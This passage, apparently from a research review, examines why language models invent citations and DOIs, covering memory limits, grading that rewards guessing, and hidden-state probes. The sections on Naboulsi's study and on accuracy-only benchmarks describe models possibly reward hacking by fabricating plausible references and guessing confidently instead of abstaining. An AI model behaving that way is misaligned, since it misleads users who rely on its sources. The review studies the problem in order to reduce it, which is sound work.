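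The other experiments started from Qwen3.5-2B, a pretrained model with 2 billion parameters. Guo and Li fine-tuned it with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones, called an adapter. The model had to recognise 10,000 facts, either random 13-digit IDs or real ISBNs from the Open Library catalogue. Across twelve runs with different adapter sizes and weightings, the divergence was 14% to 22% above the minimum. The ISBN runs did no better or worse on this measure than the random-ID runs, so Guo and Li conclude that pretraining sped up learning without changing the final trade-off.

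The ISBN task is closer to real references than random letters are, but it differs from citing a book because the model was given only numbers and never had to connect one with a title. A non-fact was any valid-looking ISBN outside the chosen 10,000, and a few of these may belong to real books. Guo and Li copied the first four digits of each non-fact from real ISBNs and randomised the next eight. They describe this as preserving publisher prefixes, but the publisher's code comes after those four digits. The model could therefore have rejected some non-facts because their publisher codes looked unusual.

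A more serious limitation is that Guo and Li did not measure how much information the weights held. The 12% and the 14–22% describe the shape of the output scores, and a model could store far more about the facts than those scores express and still produce scores of the predicted shape. The experiments also covered only small amounts of memory. Where facts were sparse, the reported figures were about 1.6 to 3.4 bits per fact, well below the 10-bit case in the table.

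The adapters may have had unused capacity. Their scores carried only 0.17 to 0.27 bits per trainable parameter, compared with about 2 bits in the small transformers. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) reports 2.00 bits per parameter for an adapter on a different model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, and notes that its true capacity may be higher. At that rate, Guo and Li's larger adapter, with 208,896 parameters, could hold about 418,000 bits, which is more than the roughly 313,000 needed for an exact list of the 10,000 random IDs.

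This comparison is rough because the models and tasks differ. Guo and Li reply that an adapter can make only limited adjustments to a frozen model, and that the budget in their theorem is the information a model actually uses for the facts, regardless of its nominal size. But in that case, the errors may have come from training that left capacity unused, or from weights that held more information than the scores reflected.

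### Whether large models run out of memory

The same doubt applies to large models. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained small GPT-style models on random data and estimated a capacity of about 3.6 bits per parameter. If this holds at much larger sizes, a model with 100 billion parameters can store about 360 billion bits. Storing 100 million 13-digit identifiers in full would take about 4.3 billion bits, a little over 1% of that capacity.

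Identifiers share the model's limited memory with everything else in the training data, though. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an estimate that memorising every fact in Wikidata, a large public database, would take about 1,000 billion parameters and 100 passes through the data. Guo and Li argue that random facts get the lowest priority. Grammar and general rules appear throughout the training text, so learning them reduces the training loss the most. Common training methods also discourage a model from memorising details that don't help with other text.

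They cite experiments by Pan, Wang and Li on 400,000 synthetic personal profiles. A model with about 253 million parameters reached about 40% accuracy on people who appeared four times in training, and a model with 7.2 million parameters got almost all of them wrong. Both models wrote fluent but false profiles where they lacked the facts. Most scholarly references are probably rare in training data too, so a model with plenty of total capacity could still store few of their identifiers.

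*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) offers some evidence against memory as the main limit. It analyses 4 million responses from 13 models and distinguishes facts a model hasn't stored from facts it has stored but fails to recall. By its estimate, GPT-5 and Gemini-3 store 95% to 98% of the facts in its benchmark, and many errors that people had attributed to missing knowledge are failures of recall. Letting a model reason before answering corrects a substantial fraction of these failures. These figures apply to the benchmark's facts and may not carry over to the serial numbers of obscure articles.

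The first view is therefore most convincing if "limited memory" means the amount of memory that training happens to give to rare facts. That reading is harder to test because no one has measured that amount independently in a large model. Guo and Li estimate it from the same scores whose errors it is supposed to explain.

### Patterns and unseen facts

Real references are only partly random. Many publishers build DOIs by rule, and Naser's text classifier could tell many fabricated citations from real ones without a list of facts. The theorem applies only to the part of a reference that follows no pattern, such as a serial number.

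It also assumes a closed world, in which the training data contains every fact and everything else is false. But an article missing from the data may still exist. Xu and colleagues relax this assumption by letting general rules and isolated facts together determine what is true, so a claim missing from the data can be correct. The information a model takes from its training data then includes the rules, the isolated facts, and incidental details of which examples were included. If the total is limited, learning more rules leaves less room for isolated facts, so a model that performs well on new cases may still fail to recognise a false serial number.

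### From judging claims to answering questions

The largest difference between the theorem's setting and a fabricated DOI is that Guo and Li's models judge claims they are given, while a chatbot has to generate the DOI itself. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai et al., 2025) connects the two tasks by showing that the rate at which a model generates errors is at least roughly twice its error rate when judging validity. This result belongs to the second view below.

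Wang, Xu and Guo (2026), in *The Cost of Compression*, apply the memory argument to direct question answering. Each question in their setup has one correct answer out of $K$, chosen at random, so perfect recall takes $\log_2 K$ bits per fact, or about 3.3 bits for ten possible answers. With less memory than that, a model must get some answers wrong even on facts it saw in training. When they fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on made-up names paired with random digits, using an adapter of fixed size, errors on the trained facts rose with the number of facts.

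Under this formula, a model with 2 bits of memory per fact and ten possible answers must be wrong at least 19% of the time. It reaches this minimum by spreading its memory evenly over all the facts. Every answer is then equally likely to be wrong, so no confidence score could pick out the errors.

The model could instead store 60% of the facts exactly and nothing about the rest. If it guessed on the rest, it would be wrong 36% of the time overall. But it could distinguish these guesses from stored facts, so it could abstain instead of guessing and make no errors. Limited memory therefore doesn't by itself force confident errors on questions like these. Which strategy is better depends on how training scores an abstention.

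This way out relies on a generous assumption in the main version of Wang and colleagues' theory that the model knows, without using any memory, which questions it has stored answers for. For citations, knowing this is itself a membership test. A model asked for the DOI of an unfamiliar article has to recognize that it hasn't stored the title, and there are far more plausible titles than real ones. If titles were random, Guo and Li's result implies that the model would need about 10 bits per article, in addition to the memory for the DOI, to mistake no more than 0.1% of unfamiliar titles for stored ones. Real titles follow patterns, so the figure is only a rough guide, but it shows how Guo and Li's theorem could apply to a model that generates references.

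### What limited memory means for probes

Because a probe reads hidden states, it might seem to escape a limit on output scores. But a model without a search tool computes its hidden states from its weights and the text in front of it, and the probe computes its score from those states. If $T$ stands for the scores that any such detector gives to all the claims, then

$$I(T;\mathcal{K}) \leq I(W;\mathcal{K}).$$

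Under the data-processing inequality, the output of a calculation cannot contain more information about the facts than its inputs do. This holds for a probe of any complexity at any layer, and for token entropy, P(True) and agreement between repeated samples. Xu and colleagues' limit on false positives therefore applies to all of them, with $R$ set to the number of bits per fact in the weights.

A probe receives outside information from its training labels. When facts follow no pattern, these labels can help the probe learn to read the hidden states, but they contain no direct information about facts outside the training set. The ceiling therefore still holds when researchers test the probe on new facts. A registry lookup is different because the registry stores its list of DOIs outside the model. Guo and Li explain the success of search tools in the same way.

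For a model exactly at Guo and Li's bound, the output score already carries all the information the weights hold about the facts. A probe could do no better than that score, because nothing in the model would distinguish a fact from an accepted non-fact.

A probe can outperform the output score only if the score omits information that the weights hold. Suppose the weights hold 10 bits per fact but the output score carries only 2. If every fact must be accepted, a detector using the output score will also accept at least 25% of non-facts, while a probe that recovered everything in the weights could accept as few as about 0.1%.

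The recall failures in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* suggest that large models do waste information in this way, at least on facts they have stored. These failures do not yet show that hidden states reveal when a DOI is invented. Guo and Li's models would be a good place to test this, because every fact and non-fact is known exactly and the output scores have already been measured against the bound, but Guo and Li report no probes of these models.

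## Second view: training and grading reward a confident answer

Limited memory can explain why a model lacks an article's DOI, but not why it answers anyway instead of saying that it doesn't know. Adam Kalai, Ofir Nachum and Edwin Zhang of OpenAI and Santosh Vempala of Georgia Tech argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that learning to imitate text makes some errors unavoidable for a base model, and that the tests developers use to compare finished models then reward guessing over admitting ignorance.

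### Generating and recognising valid statements

The paper relates generating text to a yes-or-no task: deciding whether a given statement is valid. Suppose the plausible statements consist of valid ones, $\mathcal{V}$, and errors, $\mathcal{E}$. Half of the test items are valid statements drawn as often as they occur in real text, and the other half are random errors. Any language model can take this test, because it gives each statement $x$ a probability $\hat{p}(x)$. It answers "valid" if $\hat{p}(x)$ is above $1/|\mathcal{E}|$ and "error" otherwise. If $\text{err}_{\text{yes/no}}$ is the share of test items it gets wrong, the share of errors in the text it generates satisfies

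$$\text{err} \geq 2\,\text{err}_{\text{yes/no}} - \frac{|\mathcal{V}|}{|\mathcal{E}|} - \delta.$$

The last term, $\delta$, measures miscalibration. It compares the total probability the model gives to the statements it accepts with the share of real text those statements make up. Training on next-token prediction tends to keep $\delta$ small, because a model with a large $\delta$ could reduce its loss just by scaling the probabilities of those statements up or down.

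The bound follows from the two ways of failing the test. If the model accepts 10% of all errors, it gives each accepted error a probability above $1/|\mathcal{E}|$, so it generates these errors more than 10% of the time. If a calibrated model rejects valid statements that make up 10% of real text, it must still give about 10% of its probability to the statements it rejects. When errors far outnumber valid statements, few of the rejected statements are valid, so nearly all of that 10% goes to errors. The factor of 2 appears because errors and valid statements each make up half of the test.

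### Facts that appear once in training

Birthdays follow no pattern, so if the training text never gives a person's birthday, the model cannot tell the right date from the 364 wrong ones. It can do no better than chance on the yes-or-no task, so if it gives a date, it will almost always be wrong.

The paper estimates how often this happens by adapting Alan Turing's method for measuring how much a sample has missed. The share of the sample made up of items that appear exactly once is roughly the chance that the next item will be new. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear exactly once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The exact theorem subtracts correction terms from this bound. Leaving $\delta$ aside, they total about 2 percentage points for 100 million training examples and about 12 for one million.

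The facts that appear once are only an indicator. A model might remember all of them, and the theorem would still predict errors on the facts that never appeared. In Guo and Li's argument, by contrast, the model has seen the facts but lacks the memory to store them exactly. Serial numbers in DOIs fit both arguments, since they follow no useful pattern and the training text may contain a little-cited article's DOI once or not at all.

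However, the theorem doesn't imply that the errors will be confident. The paper shows that its bound is nearly tight by constructing a calibrated model that has memorized every answer it has seen and otherwise spreads its probability evenly. If that model never abstains, it gives a memorized birthday a probability of 1 and each invented one a probability of 1/365, so token probability would separate the two perfectly.

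In one of the paper's examples, DeepSeek-V3 was asked three times for Adam Kalai's birthday and told to answer only if it knew. It answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, although his birthday is in the autumn. Each answer was worded confidently, but comparing them would have exposed the guess. To explain errors that look certain on other measures too, the second view has to rely on what happens after next-token training. The paper reprints OpenAI's results for GPT-4, whose probabilities on multiple-choice questions were well calibrated before reinforcement learning and much less so afterwards.

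### Why right-or-wrong grading favours guessing

A right-or-wrong test gives one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with probability $c$ of being right earns $c$ points on average, so guessing scores better than abstaining even when $c$ is 1/365. Of the ten influential benchmarks reviewed in the paper, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a ten-point scale on which "I don't know" may score lower than a fairly helpful answer containing invented facts.

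*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026, the *Nature* version) shows how judging by accuracy alone can affect the choice of a model. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answers almost everything and gets more than three-quarters of it wrong. GPT-5-mini often abstains and makes far fewer errors, but its accuracy is slightly lower, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would prefer the model that guesses.

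Their remedy is to deduct points for wrong answers and to state the deduction in the question. For a confidence threshold $t$, a correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs $t/(1-t)$ points. At a 90% threshold, the cost is $0.9/0.1 = 9$ points, and an answer with probability $c$ of being right earns on average

$$c - 9(1-c) = 10c - 9.$$

This is positive only if $c$ is above 0.9. The table gives the average score for answering at four thresholds.

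| Threshold | Cost of a wrong answer | Score at 30% confidence | Score at 80% confidence | Score at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (ordinary grading) | 0 | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| 50% | 1 | −0.40 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| 75% | 3 | −1.80 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 90% | 9 | −6.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 |

Stating the rule in the prompt matters because whether a model should guess depends on the penalty for a wrong answer, and a model tuned to one hidden penalty would do badly under another. With the rule stated, a single model could in principle do best at every threshold. Evaluators can also check whether the model abstains appropriately as the threshold changes, without asking it to give its confidence as a percentage.

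Kalai and colleagues added the rule to SimpleQA questions and tested four leading models of late 2025, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. All four abstained more often as the threshold rose, but not enough. At thresholds of 75% and 90%, each scored below zero, the score it would have received for never answering. At the 75% threshold, this means that fewer than 75% of each model's attempted answers were right.

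In a simple check, each model answered twice, judged whether its two answers were consistent, and abstained if they weren't. This raised every model's score under the stated penalties, but lowered accuracy under ordinary grading because some of the withheld answers were right. The models' answers therefore contained information about their errors that the models did not fully use without the check.

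### Fabricated citations before and after post-training

These results show that common tests reward guessing, but not whether such rewards cause models to invent references. Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, studied that question in experiments, registering the hypotheses and analysis in advance. Reward hacking means scoring well on a stand-in for a goal while doing worse on the goal itself. Here the stand-in would be an answer that looks well sourced.

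The study's 900 questions cover US federal case law, scientific literature and medical literature. In each field, 100 questions concern well-known works, 100 concern real but obscure works with 2 to 49 citations, and 100 have no correct citation. The obscure works were meant to help distinguish fabrication caused by ignorance from fabrication caused by incentives. A model probably hasn't memorised these works, so if ignorance alone caused fabrication, it should respond to them much as it does to questions with no correct citation. Naboulsi predicted that post-training would raise fabrication most for the obscure works, where the incentive to invent a reference is strongest.

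Twelve checkpoints, or saved versions of a model, answered every question. They came from three series: Tülu 3 with 8 billion parameters, Tülu 3 with 70 billion, and OLMo 2 with 13 billion. Both Tülu 3 series are built on Llama 3.1. The four checkpoints in each series are the base model, the model after supervised fine-tuning (learning to imitate example answers), the model after preference optimisation (making preferred answers more likely), and the final released model. A response counted as a fabrication if it contained any fabricated citation, so responses without citations did not count.

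On the obscure works, the estimated fabrication rate rose from 4.8% for base models to 56.7% at the final stage. The base models' rate is low partly because they seldom cite anything, even when asked for sources, so it isn't evidence that they are more careful. Only 5.3% of responses from the OLMo 2 base model contained a citation, compared with 76.3% from its final version.

Fabrication rose about as steeply for well-known works as for obscure ones, so the predicted extra rise for obscure works did not appear. This null result was weak at first, because with twelve checkpoints the study had only a 73% chance of detecting an effect of the expected size. Naboulsi then added three checkpoints, which raised that chance to 83%, and the estimated extra rise became slightly negative. With all fifteen checkpoints, fabrication on obscure works rose from 8.1% to 44.8%, a smaller rise than with the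 original twelve.

The timing of the rise counts against a simple version of the second view. The odds of fabrication were 10 times those of the base models after supervised fine-tuning, 17 times after preference optimisation, and no higher at the final stage. Most of the increase therefore came from imitating example answers, before any training on preferences or rewards. Grading could still be indirectly responsible if it leads developers to choose example answers that nearly always give the user some answer, but the study didn't examine how developers chose the examples.

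### The effect of asking for citations

The clearest result comes from changing only the prompt. When the prompt asked for at least two academic citations, the post-trained models' fabrication rate rose from 34.2% to 73.7%. The base models' rate fell from 9.0% to 0.8%, mostly because they stopped citing. The two changes, +39.5 and −8.3 points, differ by 47.8 points.

A longer answer has more room for citations, so Naboulsi also tried a prompt that asked for an answer of similar length without mentioning sources. Post-trained models fabricated 28.4 points less often with this prompt than with the request for citations. The gap was 12.6 points before correcting for fabrications that the bibliographic databases had wrongly accepted as real. Both figures support the view that asking for citations increases fabrication, apart from any effect of answer length.

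The fall in base models is less consistent. Qwen2.5-72B, the only base model among the three added checkpoints, rose from 47.8% to 71.7% when asked for citations, much as post-trained models do, and Naboulsi could not explain why. With this model included, the difference between post-trained and base models was still 41.5 points.

Instruction-following alone could produce the same pattern. Post-training teaches a model to do what the user asks, so if the user asks for two citations and the model can't retrieve any, it may invent two, even if no reward ever favoured fabrication. The length control doesn't address this, since asking for a longer answer is a different instruction. Naboulsi concludes that fake citations are "possibly, but not proven" a form of reward hacking, and that settling the question would take an experiment that changes the reward during training.

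### What a judge of surface features prefers

In another experiment, Naboulsi tested whether a judge that does not check if cited works exist would favour the models that fabricate more. This simple statistical judge used only the number of citations, their formatting, and how plausible the author names and venues looked. Given pairs of responses from OLMo 2's base and final versions, it preferred the final version 86% of the time.

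Almost all of this preference came from the judge rewarding models for citing more, and convincing names or formatting added very little. Among the 904 pairs with equal numbers of citations, the preference fell to 52%, and 856 of those pairs were ties.

This makes the reward explanation somewhat plausible. Naboulsi trained the judge on responses from the Tülu 3 models, half of them from post-trained versions, and the judge apparently learned to tell the two halves apart. If so, the 86% shows that post-training changed the surface of citations similarly in both families, but not that the reward models or human raters used in actual training count citations.

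### How reliable the fabrication rates are

All the fabrication rates depend on an automated check. A program first looked up each citation in bibliographic databases, and a language model with web search then reviewed most of them, including all those the databases had not confirmed. On a sample of 150 citations that Naboulsi labelled by hand, the combined check caught 78% of the fabrications, and 78% of the citations it flagged were fabricated. Nobody else labelled the sample, so we don't know how often a second person would agree with the labels.

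The judge model also became stricter partway through the study. It labeled 37% of the first 16,500 citations as fabricated and about 49% of the later ones, although the mix of citations had hardly changed. Naboulsi found no sign that this shift affected some training stages more than others, so the differences between base and post-trained models are more reliable than any single rate, such as the 56.7%. The study covers only open models of 8 to 72 billion parameters, and the rates may be quite different in the largest commercial systems.

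### Rewards for calibrated confidence

Several groups have changed the reward itself, though for question answering in general and not for citations. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had a model give an answer together with a confidence $q$ between 0 and 1. With $y = 1$ for a correct answer and $y = 0$ for a wrong one, the reward is

$$R = y - (q - y)^2.$$

The squared term is the Brier score, a standard penalty for misjudged probabilities. If the answer has probability $p$ of being right, the average reward is $p^2 - (q-p)^2$. The model therefore earns the most reward by choosing the answer most likely to be right and stating its true probability. With a 60% chance of being right, it earns 0.36 on average if it states 60% and 0.27 if it states 90%.

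Damani and colleagues show that some penalties for bad calibration don't work. Log loss, for example, also favours honest probabilities, but it can reward a deliberately wrong answer more than an honest one. A model with a 50% chance of being right would average $0.5 - 0.69 = -0.19$ for an honest answer, but would get 0 for a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a survey, attributes the Brier score's advantage to its limited range, since the penalty can never exceed the one point given for a correct answer.

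When a model states its confidence, someone still has to decide when that confidence is too low. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) instead trains the model to follow a threshold given in the prompt, much as Kalai and colleagues propose. An earlier method with the same aim failed, its developers reported, because the model did not learn to behave differently at different thresholds. So putting the threshold in the prompt and rewarding the model according to it is evidently not always enough.

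Some training methods also depend on confidence scores that can miss fabricated facts. *CalibraRL* (2026) trains models that answer from supplied documents to abstain when uncertain, and it measures confidence by the average probability of the answer's tokens. This measure needs no extra samples, but it would give an invented identifier made of likely tokens a high confidence score.

### What a reward for abstaining needs

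Suppose a model can offer 100 references, 60 real and 40 invented, but has no information about which are which. If each real reference earns 1 point and each invented one loses 1 point, offering them all scores $60 - 40 = 20$, so the model should offer all 100. If each invented reference loses 9 points instead, offering them all scores $60 - 360 = -300$, so the model should offer none, and the 60 real references are withheld too. Changing the penalty cannot make the model withhold only the invented references.

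The reward used by Damani and colleagues has the same limit. Without any information about individual references, the model does best by stating 60% confidence in each one, which is perfectly calibrated and gives an average reward of 0.36. If it could distinguish real references from invented ones, it would state 100% for the real ones and 0% for the invented ones, and the average reward would rise to 0.60. But it can get this higher reward only if something in its computation differs between the two kinds of reference.

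On SimpleQA, the two-answer check suggests that recalled and invented answers often differ in a way that shows when the model answers twice. The check can't detect a fabrication that the model repeats. Training might help with repeated fabrications if the hidden states contain a difference that the answers don't show, and Naboulsi's probe found one in a small model. But if the hidden states are the same for a recalled DOI and an invented one, rewarding abstention can't teach the model to tell them apart on new articles.

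## Third view: the hidden state keeps a difference that the output loses

The third view is that hidden states differ between recalled and invented facts, but the model loses this difference when it turns those states into output. Liang, Miikkulainen and Fiete (2026) make the fullest case for this view in *Attractor Geometry of Transformer Memory*. They argue that hidden states reliably show whether the model knows an answer, and that the output layer "systematically erases" this information. If they are right, a developer could catch invented DOIs by reading the hidden states, without changing what the model has memorised.

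### Memorised codes and regions of attraction

Liang and colleagues chose a task that resembles recalling a DOI's serial number. They made up 1,600 entities with names like E000417 and gave each a random five-digit code. They taught the codes to Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with LoRA adapters, the small trainable add-ons that Guo and Li also used. Each entity appeared about 100 times in training, in 53 phrasings. Unlike with real DOIs, the researchers know exactly which codes the model has had a chance to learn.

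When asked about entities that were not in the training data, the model still produced five-digit codes. One adapter gave the same code, 95991, for two of these entities.

Liang and colleagues describe the hidden state as a point that moves through a space of 2,048 dimensions as the model computes. In their account, learning a fact creates a region, called an attractor basin, that pulls nearby points toward its centre, and from there the model generates the right code. Different phrasings of a question therefore end up in nearly the same place. To test how strong the pull is, they added random noise to the model's input vectors. The results indicate that the regions exist but are narrow. Noise of 0.5% of the vectors' size caused no errors, 1% caused errors about 6% of the time, and 2% caused them nearly always.

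On this view, an unlearned entity has no region of its own, so the hidden state drifts. The output layer still produces a code because the adapter has made the whole model more likely to answer with digits.

The data don't fully fit this account. For 31 of 60 questions about unlearned entities, the hidden state ended up in the region of some other entity, and the model was more confident on these (average entropy 0.16) than on the other 29 (0.44). Some of the most confident fabrications may therefore occur because the hidden state lands in the wrong region. *Hallucination as Trajectory Commitment* (2026) models hallucination as a separate stable region that the model rarely leaves after entering.

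### The margin and how it compares with entropy

To measure how close a hidden state is to a memorised fact, Liang and colleagues compute a centre $m_i$ for each learned entity $i$ by averaging the final-layer hidden states from several phrasings of the question. For a new question $x$ with hidden state $h(x)$, taken just before the first digit, the geometric margin is the distance to the nearest centre:

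$$\delta(x) = \min_i \lVert h(x) - m_i \rVert.$$

A small margin suggests that the model is recalling the code, and a large one suggests that it is making the code up. The table gives averages for the 450 test questions, with entropy in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits).

| Question about | Number | Correct | Entropy | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A learned entity | 200 | 100% | 0.000 | 22.0 |
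| A learned entity, in a new phrasing | 50 | 100% | 0.000 | 34.9 |
| A learned entity, with a conflicting code in the prompt | 50 | 32% | 0.111 | 102.2 |
| An unlearned entity | 100 | 0% | 0.382 | 133.1 |
| An unlearned entity, with its code in the prompt | 50 | 0% | 0.486 | 149.8 |

The margin separated learned entities in familiar phrasings from unlearned entities with an AUROC of 1.000. Liang and colleagues stress that an entropy threshold strict enough to catch every invented code would also reject 99.5% of the correct codes, while a margin threshold that caught every invented code would reject no correct ones.

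That contrast makes entropy look much worse than it is. Its AUROC on the same questions was 0.981, so the output had kept most of the difference in this experiment. The 99.5% figure depends on the single hardest case, because one invented code with entropy as low as a recalled code's is enough to require an extreme threshold. About 13% of the invented codes had entropy near zero, but a looser threshold could catch most of the other 87% while wrongly flagging few recalled codes.

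Over all 450 questions, a linear probe on the hidden states scored 0.964, no better than entropy at 0.967. With a second adapter, trained in stages alongside a small network that estimates the margin, entropy scored only 0.623 and a probe scored 0.982. The second result is much better evidence for the third view, though it is unclear why entropy did so badly with that adapter.

The paper's appendix is also inconsistent about the training data. According to one passage, the data included 1,000 examples of unknown entities paired with refusals, but according to a table caption, it included none. If it did include them, the adapter had some training in telling learned entities from unlearned ones, which makes the clean separation less surprising.

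### Whether the margin requires knowing what the model has memorised

The margin would be much more useful if it also worked on facts from ordinary pretraining. Liang and colleagues asked the unmodified Qwen model 196 questions about national capitals, official languages and continents. It answered 149 correctly. The margin separated right answers from wrong ones perfectly, with an AUROC of 1.000, compared with 0.622 for entropy and 0.809 for a linear probe.

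However, the perfect score doesn't show that the hidden states carry information about correctness, because the centres came from the 149 questions that the model had answered correctly, and the margin was then tested on those same questions. Each correct answer had a centre made from its own hidden states, and none of the wrong answers did. If someone picked 149 of the 196 questions at random, labelled them correct, and built centres from them, those questions would also lie close to their own centres, and the other 47 would lie further from any centre. The AUROC would probably be close to 1 even though the labels meant nothing.

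The same worry applies to the invented codes, because every learned entity had a centre and no unlearned one did. However, having a centre was not always enough for the margin to separate the two groups, which rules out the simplest version of the worry. When Liang and colleagues trained adapters on a single phrasing, the adapters recalled every code in that phrasing, but with 1,600 entities the margin's AUROC was between 0.31 and 0.65, depending on the type and size of adapter. A model can therefore recall a code perfectly without forming a region that the margin can detect. A little-cited article's DOI probably appears in training in only one or two contexts, which is closer to the single phrasing than to the 53.

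A fairer test is to build centres from one kind of fact and apply them to another. Centres built from capitals had an AUROC of 0.171 on languages, far worse than guessing, and 0.528 on continents. Liang and colleagues also trained a small network, using only capitals, to estimate the margin from the hidden state alone. The network and entropy both scored 1.000 on languages, while on continents the network scored 0.620 and entropy 0.512. Pooling the two kinds of question makes the network look much better than entropy, at 0.887 against 0.670, but its advantage is small on continents and absent on languages.

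On TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to trigger common misconceptions, centres built from the model's own correct answers gave an AUROC of 0.858, while centres built from capitals gave 0.476.

The exact margin therefore can't detect unknown fabrications. Building a centre for an article's DOI requires looking up the DOI to confirm that the model recalls it correctly, and that lookup already shows whether the model made it up. If an article has no centre, a large margin could mean either that the model invented the DOI or that it memorised the DOI but nobody has built the centre yet. A network that estimates the margin avoids storing the centres, but it has to be trained on examples already known to be recalled or fabricated. That makes it a probe, and its value depends on how well it generalises to new references.

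Whether geometric signals work also seems to depend on why a question has no answer. *Geometric Deviation as an Unsupervised Pre-Generation Reliability Signal* (2026) reports a signal that needs no labels and appears before the model writes anything. It works on undefined mathematical operations and on code that mixes incompatible data types, but not on factual questions in general. A request for the DOI of a nonexistent article looks like any other request for a DOI, so it probably belongs with the factual questions.

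### Confident errors in larger models

Liang and colleagues also argue that the problem grows with scale. They define $C$ as the share of a model's wrong answers that have an output entropy below 0.1 nats, and find that

$$C = e^{-c/\bar{\Delta}},$$

where $\bar{\Delta}$ is the average gap, on wrong answers, between the raw scores of the two most probable tokens, and $c$ is a constant.

The formula follows from two observations. Entropy is below 0.1 when the gap exceeds about 5, which makes the top token roughly 150 times as probable as the runner-up. And the gaps on wrong answers approximately follow an exponential distribution, with many small gaps and a few large ones. The chance that an exponentially distributed gap with average $\bar{\Delta}$ exceeds 5 is $e^{-5/\bar{\Delta}}$. (The value of $c$ that fits the data best is 5.9, because the distribution isn't exactly exponential.)

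On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, the average gap was 0.86 for Qwen2.5-0.5B and 3.01 for Qwen2.5-14B. With $c = 5$, the formula predicts that 0.3% of the smaller model's errors and 19% of the larger model's are confident. The measured shares were 0.3% and 21%. The larger model answered 68% of the questions correctly, compared with 18% for the smaller one, but confident errors still rose from about 0.2% of all answers to about 7%. On NQ-Open, another question set, they rose from 0.1% to 18%.

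The share of errors that are confident depends on more than model size. On TriviaQA, it was 20% for Mistral-7B but 6% for the larger Falcon3-10B. The study included no models above 14 billion parameters, so it provides little evidence about the largest current models.

The law also doesn't show that entropy gets worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. The gaps on right answers may grow too, so entropy could separate them just as well or even better. Results from a fixed cut-off of 0.1 also depend on the scale of the raw scores. Halving all of Qwen2.5-14B's raw scores would halve its average gap, and the formula would then predict that only about 4% of its errors are confident, although the model would hold no more information than before.

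A separate test is more relevant. Among answers with entropy below 0.1, entropy had an AUROC of 0.54, while linear probes trained only on less confident answers reached 0.75. Entropy was at a disadvantage here, since choosing answers by their low entropy leaves it little room to vary. Still, 0.75 is well above chance, and the probes had to carry over to a kind of answer they hadn't seen in training. A later section asks whether this holds up in other studies. (Liang and colleagues read 0.75 as meaning that a quarter of confident errors leave no internal trace, but an AUROC is a rate over pairs of answers and can't be converted into a share of errors.)

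They also trained small networks of different widths to memorise codes. In the widest network, 99% of answers about unlearned codes were confident, compared with 52% in the narrowest. The margin also separated learned from unlearned codes far better in the widest network. But every network had the same length of training, and accuracy on the learned codes fell from 90% in the narrowest to 55% in the widest, so the wider networks were also less well trained for the task.

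### Right answers the model doesn't select

Other evidence for the third view comes from errors where the right answer is visible partway through the computation. In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Ruscio and Thompson (2026) tested eight open models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on 500 questions from PopQA, a set of factual questions, many about obscure subjects. For each failure, they checked the layers between 40% and 90% of the way through the model to see whether the first token of the right answer stood out from up to eight decoys. The decoys were answers to other questions of the same type, such as other birthplaces.

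They used three methods to read the hidden states. The simplest, the logit lens, applies the model's own output layer to an intermediate hidden state. It ranked the right token above every decoy in 23% to 42% of failures. A trained probe found the right token in 27% to 31% of failures, while the same probe trained on random labels found it in 10% to 15%, about the rate expected from guessing among nine candidates. The methods often found the right token in different failures, and all three found it in only 10% to 16%.

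So for a substantial minority of wrong answers, the hidden state probably contains some information about the right one. In another test, Ruscio and Thompson edited the final hidden state so that the right token scored as it typically does in successful answers. This put the right token first in 83% to 92% of failures, but only 31% to 38% of the full answers were then correct, because getting one token right doesn't ensure the rest.

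This evidence has the same weakness as the margin for detecting fabrication, because Ruscio and Thompson had to know the right answer to look for it. If a user asks for the DOI of an article that doesn't exist, there is no right token to find. Finding the right answer also doesn't show that the model represents its chosen answer as wrong.

### High confidence in diffusion models

The models discussed so far write from left to right. A diffusion language model starts with a row of blanks and fills them in over several steps, beginning with the positions where its confidence is highest. *Unsure but Certain* (Yadav, Patro and Agneeswaran, 2026) tested one such model, LLaDA-8B, on school mathematics problems with swapped letters in the text. The swaps cut its accuracy from 56% to 37%, but its average confidence fell only from 0.988 to 0.982. The AUROC of that confidence fell from 0.666 to 0.575.

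In one experiment, Yadav and colleagues gave a model garbled problems, and all 232 of its errors had a confidence of at least 0.95. They then asked the model to rewrite each problem cleanly and solve its own version. On average, the rewritten problems contained 74% of the original numbers, so the model could often recover much of the intended question. But it reached the right answer in only 23% of cases, and in 27% it repeated its original mistake. Llama 3 8B, an ordinary left-to-right model, did about as well as the first model at rewriting and solving, but only 2% of its errors had a confidence of at least 0.95.

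The figure of 232 out of 232 is less important than it looks. In the main experiment, 99.2% of LLaDA's errors scored above 0.95, and temperature scaling cut that to 0.4% without changing the AUROC. Yadav and colleagues therefore call the cluster of high scores a surface symptom and treat the poor ranking as the real problem.

One of their probes used the hidden states to detect typing errors in a problem, with an AUROC above 0.99. The same probe scored only 0.533 at detecting wrong answers, because it responded to the question and not to the answer. A high score like the first is therefore easy to misread as evidence that the hidden states reveal wrong answers. A probe trained on right and wrong answers did better, at 0.665, and a similar one raised the AUROC for Llama 3 8B from 0.628 to 0.721. In both kinds of model, then, the hidden states held information about correctness that the confidence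 score missed.

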